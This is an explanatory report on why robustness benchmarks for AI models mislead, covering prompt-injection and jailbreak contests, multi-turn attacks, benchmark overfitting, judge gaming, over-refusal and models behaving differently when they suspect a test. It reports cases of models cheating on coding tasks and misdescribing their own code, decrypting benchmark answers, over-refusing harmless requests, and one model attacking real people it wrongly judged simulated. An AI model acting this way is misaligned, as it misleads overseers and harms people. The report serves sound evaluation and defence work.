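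This is consistent with the result from Li and colleagues, who found that much of a model's accuracy under attack remains when the pictures change. Taori and colleagues measured accuracy without an attack and found that robustness methods seldom improve it when the pictures change. A company whose cameras will face new conditions but no attackers therefore has little reason to pay for adversarial training.

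Taori and colleagues compared networks with and without adversarial training on videos, counting a model as correct only if it was right on the worst frame in a group of nearly identical ones. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models did 6.7 points better than their accuracy on single frames would predict. But ResNet-50 networks with this training were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than those without it, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy. There were exceptions, including a test of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained model beat its counterpart without that training by 5.7 points.

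Gains on corrupted images carry over just as poorly to adversarial attacks. CARD-Deck, which topped RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corrupted images, had 1.0% robust accuracy when Li and colleagues attacked it.

### Edits and injections in language models

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in decision models, which choose an option, judge a statement or give a score without writing any text. Companies use them for jobs such as filtering content or choosing which tool an agent should use. The attacker either edited the input in ways that should not change the right answer, such as misspelling or rewording it, or added an instruction to give a particular wrong answer.

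The edits came from attacks on a model called Jev, which the researchers then tried on five others. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one:

| Model | Edits | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| KEV | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 19.5% | 28.7% |
| Bosun | 22.5% | 47.9% |
| AutoTrust | 12.5% | 64.6% |
| OpenJEV | 12.8% | 86.3% |

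The two models that best resisted edits were the worst at resisting injections. Resisting an edit mostly requires understanding the text, while resisting an injection requires recognizing whose instructions to follow, so a model could plausibly be good at only one. Five models are too few to show that the two skills conflict, but the larger comparison includes similar cases, such as a Perplexity model that failed on 3.2% of altered pictures and followed 45.7% of the instructions that attackers added to its questions.

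The models' rankings also changed with the task. Of the five models in the table, OpenJEV was the most vulnerable to edits on one version of a task of detecting injected instructions and the least vulnerable on one version of a general-knowledge test.

Lan and colleagues counted an edit only if two other language models could still find the right answer, since an edit that changes the meaning may also change the right answer. This check cut the success rate on OpenJEV from 45.4% to 12.8%. A developer who skips it could spend money fixing failures that aren't real.

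A model can also look robust because nobody has attacked it directly. Blur, noise and similar changes fooled an image model called StandardOne-8B in 47.0% of cases, the highest rate among the five models compared. The researchers also optimised image changes against three other models. These changes fooled those three models in 56% to 65% of cases, but StandardOne-8B in only 6.2%.

*DecisionRobust* compares finished models, so it can't show what hardening one of them would do. Retraining chatbots and agents gives better evidence, but the results are mixed. GPT-5-Mini's gains extended to unsafe behaviour outside its training. Gemini's gains gave little protection against the best attack through a new tool, and GPT-5.6 did worst on attacks and areas left out of its training.

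### One message or a whole conversation

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared two ways of attacking 15 proprietary models. In one, the attacker sent a single message. In the other, the attacker could react to the model's replies over a conversation. These are the attack success rates for three of the models:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
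| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally secure in the first column, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations. Eight of the 15 models had gaps of more than 15 points between the two tests.

However, all three Amazon Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single turns, and the attack success rate on Nova Lite fell by 34.74 points. An attacker who has several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns alone shouldn't make a competent attacker less successful. The two tests must therefore also differ in something else, such as the requests, the quality of the attacks or how successes are counted. The gaps between single-turn and conversation scores are evidence that one can't substitute for the other, but they don't measure the effect of conversation length.

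The conversation scores are also fairly imprecise, because each model had only about 97 conversations (1,456 in total), with nearly five attacks in each. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the 95% margin of error on GPT-5.4's score could be as large as 9 points either way.

Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off, which gives the clearest evidence on whether reasoning itself improves robustness. Turning it on lowered the attack success rate in conversations by 44.83 percentage points. A company that switches reasoning off to save money may lose much of the robustness it measured in a benchmark.

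Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and benefits if customers distrust the usual benchmarks. *Beyond Binary Labels*, which is independent of this comparison, gives some support to the general point because it found that unsafe answers became more common as conversations went on. A chatbot developer should run both kinds of test on the same requests with the same judge to isolate the effect of conversation.

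### Whether more capable models are more robust

A robustness score can rise simply because a model has become better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for safety benchmarks where this happens. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general ability, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. For image classifiers, they used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the measure of ability. A positive correlation means that more capable models were more robust:

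| Robustness test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (language questions that fooled older models) | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE (typos, swapped words and similar edits) | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger word changes) | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks from TAP | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks from GCG | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that fooled an older classifier) | 97.9% |
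| PGD attacks on ImageNet | −41.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so AdvGLUE behaves much like another test of ability. A team that reports a better AdvGLUE score after moving to a larger model may have done nothing specific to improve robustness. Taori and colleagues' results help explain the figure for ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that one particular network got wrong. Among models better than that network, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

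Jailbreak and PGD benchmarks seem to measure something other than general capability. The negative correlations suggest that more capable models were somewhat easier to break, but the evidence is weak: with only 26 models, the plausible range for the −31.4% correlation runs from roughly −63% to +8%. The jailbreaks were also copied from attacks on other models, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

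Conley and Chang cite this work for the claim that scores on single-message safety tests correlate with capability. The claim holds for many safety benchmarks, but not for the jailbreak tests most like their own.

Newer comparisons also find little connection between capability and robustness. Davies reports an R² of 0.097 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the gains in robustness to engineering work on safeguards. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, compared 13 models' scores on difficult science questions with how often prompt injections succeeded against them. More capable models did slightly better, with a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, but with so few models this could easily be chance. In both comparisons, capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation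 in robustness between models.

Capability may matter more within one company's range. Among three Claude models, robustness increased with size, but the developer may have put more safety work into its best model. Li and colleagues found that larger image classifiers improved much more against the familiar attack than against unfamiliar ones. A developer therefore can't assume, without testing, that upgrading to a more capable model will fix a robustness problem.

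### What a public contest adds

The injection results come from a contest run by Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants planted instructions in emails, code, web pages and other material that an agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in the reply to the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%, which is close to the rate in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

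Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted message. Rates in practice are likely to be lower because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. The organisers also asked for filters to be turned off.

But a skilled attacker should do better than these averages. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

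The requirement to hide the attack lowers the success rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its reply failed the test, for example by giving the attack away, which left a success rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant if the harmful action is a payment that can't be reversed, while the 8.5% figure is more useful where a user who notices the problem can still undo it.

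Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though this is based on only 44 attacks. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who collects attacks from weak models will therefore get a test that a strong model passes easily, so collecting them from the strongest model available is better.

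### How long experts need

The best evidence that safeguards have improved against determined attackers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts try to break new models. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. This is probably the comparison that Davies reported as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

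Luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference, even though there are only two measurements. If both models were equally hard to break and search times varied as widely as waiting times for random events, a 40-fold increase would happen only about 2% of the time. A bigger concern is that AISI may have chosen this pair because the difference was so large. The models also had different safeguards, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

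The improvement is also narrow. AISI writes that the time needed is increasing "for certain models and categories of harmful requests". Its experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, cites the 40-fold figure without mentioning that it applies to biological misuse. Davies explains that companies have concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, so a model can look very robust in its maker's report while users quickly get it to write something toxic. The time needed for companies' latest models also varied, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours depending on the company, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break.

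Raising the time it takes to break a model from minutes to hours would put off many casual attackers, but it would do little against a group that can spend a week.

### Evidence from systems in use

None of the studies above, including the contests and expert tests, measures whether a better robustness score led to fewer successful attacks on a product in use, so there is very little evidence on that question.

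Some evidence comes close to measuring how hardening affects a model in real use. GAO's covert tests used public chatbots but didn't compare a model before and after hardening. OpenAI retrained its browser agent to harden it while it was in use, but published no success rates.

Incident counts would be hard to interpret even if every company published them. Many victims won't report the best attacks, because those attacks leave no trace in the agent's reply. A company that improves its monitoring may record more attacks while suffering fewer. Attackers also respond to the defence, and may switch to a competitor's product or to a part of the system the benchmark didn't cover.

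A company could get a much better answer by releasing the hardened model to a random half of its users and keeping the old one for the rest. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a successful attack that the company eventually detects, and hardening halves that rate. With 4 million conversations in each group, the company would expect to detect about 40 successful attacks on the old model and 20 on the new one. It would have about a three in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it detected only half as many attacks, it would need twice as many conversations to have the same chance.

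This design works better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A malicious web page reaches users in both groups, and its author can't choose which model reads it. Someone attempting a jailbreak can open new accounts until one gets the old model.

A smaller company won't see enough attacks for such a comparison. It could instead plant harmless injections in pages and emails that its agents read, and count how often each version follows them. This would test the whole product, with its real tools, filters and settings, but the company would still be choosing the attacks.

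## Overfitting to the benchmark

Even when the kinds of attack and input stay the same, an improvement can disappear on a fresh set of prompts. This is called *benchmark overfitting*. A developer who tries many things and keeps whatever scores best will overfit a little by accident. The score keeps improving, so the problem stays hidden until somebody runs a new test. With robust overfitting, by contrast, a team can see robust accuracy fall on its own test data.

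### Training on the benchmark's own attacks

A model that has trained on a benchmark's attacks, or on near copies, may have learned only to recognise those texts. This is hard to avoid with public test sets, because language models learn from text collected across the web. *Gate AI* (2026), written by the makers of a prompt-injection detector, calls it almost certain that well-known public collections of injections are in the pretraining data of every detector built on a modern language model. This claim is plausible, but it is inferred rather than measured.

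Overfitting shows up as a sharp drop in accuracy on new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found this drop in all ten guard models it compared. The best of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study.

The mix of harmless and harmful prompts can cause part of a gap like this. Over a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that never blocked anything would have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of about 32 points without any overfitting. But the mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's result. Even if it passed every harmless prompt, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts, and it can't have caught more than 36% of the harmful new ones.

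A more serious alternative to memorisation is that the new prompts differed in style from the public ones. Many of the new prompts were disguised as research or corporate work, while most of the harmful public ones were jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. A guard could do badly on an unfamiliar style even if it had never seen the public prompts. To separate the two explanations, a tester can write new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If the guard fails on those too, it has probably memorised the originals. If it fails only on the disguised prompts, it needs more varied training data.

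Developers can also search their training data for the test prompts. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, reports that such a search found no exact overlap, although one training set covered the same topics as the test attacks. Exact matching is a minimum check, since it would miss a reworded copy of a test prompt.

Agents that can browse the web may come across the benchmark during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers. BrowseComp tests ability, not robustness, but an agent facing a public set of prompt injections could find the list of attacks in the same way.

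### Choosing the luckiest checkpoint

A team can also overfit without training on a single test prompt. Suppose it saves 20 checkpoints (versions of the model from different points in training), all with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on 200 prompts. Chance alone spreads the results, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{200}}\approx 2.1\text{ points}.$$

The lowest of 20 such results is on average about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate, so the best checkpoint's measured rate will be about 6%. The team seems to have prevented 40% of successful attacks, though all its checkpoints are equally easy to attack. The team can't detect this error from the usual margin of error, because the 95% range for a measured rate of 6% is about 2.7% to 9.3%, which excludes the true rate of 10%.

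The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of prompts. This is the average score of the best checkpoint when every true rate is 10%:

| Checkpoints | 200 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 7.7% |

Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the bias. Its luck on the first 200 prompts has no effect on the next 200, so its expected score there is 10%. But if the team dislikes the new result and uses those prompts to pick another checkpoint, it will need a third set to test that one.

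Choosing by score is still worthwhile when the checkpoints' true rates differ. If those rates also had a spread of about 2.1 points, roughly half of the top-scoring checkpoint's apparent lead would be real. The bias is smaller when all the checkpoints are tested on the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

Overfitting can be trivial with a large test set, as Rice and colleagues found with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Language-model benchmarks are much smaller, and teams use them to choose filter thresholds, system prompts and random seeds as well as checkpoints, which increases the number of candidates. *HARC* avoids one version of the problem by training its defence with three random seeds and reporting the spread, not just the best run.

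### Learning to satisfy the judge

When training rewards answers based on a judge's verdicts, the model learns to produce whatever the judge passes, including answers it passes by mistake. For example, if the judge checks for refusal phrases, a model can pass by opening with an apology and then answering the harmful request in full.

Better judges are harder to fool, but training against one can still greatly distort the measured rate. Suppose a model gives violating answers to 30% of attacks, and the judge misses 17% of them, so the measured rate is 25%. After training against that judge, the model gives violating answers to 20% of attacks, but in a style that makes the judge miss 60% of them. The measured rate is now 8%, a drop of two thirds, although the true rate has fallen by only one third.

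The team can detect this by having people label answers again after training, since the judge's old error rates no longer apply. A less expensive check is to score the answers with a second judge that wasn't used in training. If the model's failure rate falls much faster under the first judge than under the second, the model has probably learned something specific to the first judge.

Existing judges leave plenty of room for overfitting. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of judging the same answers. One method from HarmBench was right 79.7% of the time, but the published figures imply that only about 22% of the answers were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never reported a jailbreak would have been right about 78% of the time. Only 53% of the answers the HarmBench method flagged counted as jailbreaks under *JailMeter*'s definition. Some of that disagreement may be due to definitions,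 because *JailMeter* requires a complete answer and HarmBench counts an attempt. Either way, a model could improve its score just by changing the style of its harmless answers so that the judge stops flagging them.

Coding tests provide an example of a misleading answer, though not of a model that learned it from a particular judge. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examines runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first blamed the grader, but the model had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. A judge that reads an agent's account of its work can be misled in the same way, so it's safer to check what the agent did, as AgentDojo does.

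### Refusing more

If a model starts refusing a random half of all requests, its attack success rate halves, even though it is no better at recognising attacks. It also refuses half of the legitimate requests it used to answer. This problem shows up as a rise in refusals of harmless requests. If a model goes from refusing 70% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests to refusing 90% and 30%, the difference between the two rates shrinks from 65 points to 60, which means the model has mostly become more reluctant to answer anything.

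Recent figures suggest that safety work can cause severe over-refusal but doesn't have to. Anthropic's 2025 prototype filter would have refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's 2026 stack of safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts. But training on IH-Challenge hardly affected how GPT-5-Mini handled harmless requests that resemble attacks, and *HARC* reports that over-refusal stayed at or below the original model's level for both models it trained.

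The two filter results are extreme cases, and both training methods included harmless material to keep the model useful, so these results don't show that training is safer than filters. A team that trains only on refusals should expect worse results.

The harmless requests in the test need to be similar to the harmful ones. A model that refuses every question about poisons will still answer questions about baking bread, so testing it on bread won't reveal that it refuses too much. Artificial Analysis therefore tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. Harmless test sets can also leak into training data, and a model that has learned to answer the well-known borderline questions may still refuse a customer's borderline questions. A company should add some private harmless requests from its own field.

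### Behaving differently when a test is suspected

A model may also score well because it detects that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model itself behaves in unwanted ways.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may behave no differently, so this doesn't mean that 96% of its good behaviour was an act. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary use, because if the model had the same thought in 96% of real conversations, suspicion wouldn't make its tests unrepresentative. The rate could be quite different in a jailbreak or prompt-injection benchmark.

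Given the 96%, a good score from such a model needs a further check on whether suspicion changed the result. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2 leaves out this check. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the report includes little or nothing about which way those choices went, or how far.

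Researchers can estimate the effect by adding a line to the prompt and changing nothing else. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with HarmBench requests to 35 open-weight models. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* used harmful requests to two larger models, and peralice used a coding task on which models could cheat.

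| Models | Added line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 open-weight models (Nayan and colleagues) | A grader will assess the answer | Compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% |
| The same 35 | The situation is real | Compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (*The Prompt Is the Tell*) | Safety researchers will review the answer | Refusals fell by about 34 points |
| Qwen3-235B (*The Prompt Is the Tell*) | The same | Refusals rose by 22 points |
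| Claude Fable 5.1 (peralice) | The task is part of a benchmark of agent behaviour | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (peralice) | The same | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |

Recognising a test may raise or lower a model's robustness score. Claude Opus 4.7 became less cautious when told of a review, so recognising a test could make its score worse. The models Nayan and colleagues tested complied more often with plain benchmark prompts than with prompts described as real. These results don't support their description of benchmark scores as optimistic, which they base on the idea that models may behave less safely outside a test. However, describing a request as real doesn't reproduce ordinary use, and real attackers have no reason to add such a line.

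The Fable results are the most worrying, because the newer version reacted far more strongly than the one before it. peralice calls them very tentative, and they come from a single task. If they hold up, a new version could score much better than the previous one on the same benchmark partly because it is more sensitive to being tested.

A model's belief about what a test is for may matter more than whether it notices the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agents about the test made no significant difference, but telling them its correct aim moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling them a false aim moved the results substantially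 in the other. Similarly, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it treated a harmful request in its reasoning as a test of its ability rather than a test of its boundaries.

### How much unprompted suspicion adds

An added line is an artificial cue. When models raise the possibility themselves, the effect on the overall score seems smaller, at least in open-weight models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a study by AISI and the company Goodfire in which models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of runs, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often in those runs. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by at most

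$$0.06\times 18\approx 1.1\text{ points}.$$

At a suspicion rate of 96%, the same effect would add about 17 points, but Mythos 5.2 may not react the way these models do.

Suspicion probably doesn't cause the whole difference, because blatantly harmful prompts are more likely both to look like a test and to get a refusal. To separate suspicion from refusal, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same answers. They then held those neurons at the level typical of the other sentences. The share of answers that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less.

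When researchers suppressed neurons linked to suspicion of being tested in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, refusals fell along with mentions of a test. They fell even in answers that had never mentioned one. The drop in written suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from losing the neurons' direct effect on refusal. When the researchers preserved that effect, about half of the lost refusals returned, but the mentions of a test didn't. A team that suppresses suspicion inside a model to get a more honest score may therefore weaken its refusals directly and conclude that the model is less robust than it is.

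Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable check either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six models wrote with an internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B also changed their behaviour without mentioning the review in their reasoning.

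Longer training may worsen the problem. The *OLMo 3* post reports that a model mentioned tests nearly twice as often after about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, which was the only difference between the two versions compared.

Some suspicion doesn't undermine a jailbreak test. If a model refuses because it thinks the user may be probing its limits, it could refuse a real attacker for the same reason. Suspicion is more of a problem in prompt-injection tests, because an agent may become cautious after noticing that an inbox contains six emails from people with invented-sounding names. That caution could disappear in a customer's real inbox.

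Failures still count when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nobody real is involved. A model that can wrongly convince itself that a real target is simulated can also do so outside a test.

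### What the countermeasures cost

Private test sets keep the questions out of a model's training data, but outsiders can't check them. Rotating the sets limits the damage if one leaks. Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests and has paid over $1 million in prizes since September 2024, which is more than most developers can spend. Rotation also makes scores from different years hard to compare, unless the tester also runs the previous model on the new set.

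Splitting attacks into separate sets for training, selection and the final test leaves fewer in each. A team with 1,000 attacks might train on 500, choose checkpoints with 200 and keep 300 for the final test. At a true attack success rate of 10%, the final result would have a margin of error of about ±3.4 percentage points, compared with ±1.9 if all 1,000 were available. The team should also keep each family of attacks within a single set.

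Using three judges roughly triples the cost of judging, and requiring all three to agree that an attack succeeded, as FAR.AI did, leaves more successful attacks uncounted than a looser rule would. Keeping one judge out of training and selection altogether helps most. Publishing performance on harmless requests beside every robustness score is the easiest of these measures, since it needs only a second set of prompts and one more column in the results.

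A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with. A research post on Transformer Circuits Thread reports that rewriting test inputs to be more realistic lowered internal signs of suspicion, and in the *OLMo 3* tests, FORTRESS's detailed, realistic prompts led to the fewest mentions of a test. But writing realistic tests takes skilled people a long time. Running every attack twice, once with a line about testing and once without, doubles the computing needed but shows whether the model reacts to the cue. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing descriptions of tests from pretraining data. Cam admits that the case rests heavily on intuition, and only a company that trains its own models could do it.

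### Why known attacks are still worth training on

Training on known attacks is still legitimate alongside these precautions, because many attackers reuse what they find online. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's attackers copy public jailbreaks, which succeed 30% of the time, and the other 10% adapt their attacks and succeed 60% of the time. If training on the public jailbreaks cuts the copiers' success rate to 3% and leaves the other attackers' rate unchanged, the overall rate falls from 33% to 8.7%.

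This training would be a success for a company worried about insults or petty fraud. It could still leave most of the risk from weapons in place, because the few attackers who adapt may be the most dangerous. The 90% figure is invented. A company should estimate its own by checking how many of the attacks in its logs match published ones, though the attacks it failed to notice are more likely to be new.

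A developer that trains a model on all the known attacks should report the result as resistance to known attacks, and measure robustness with attacks that weren't used in training.
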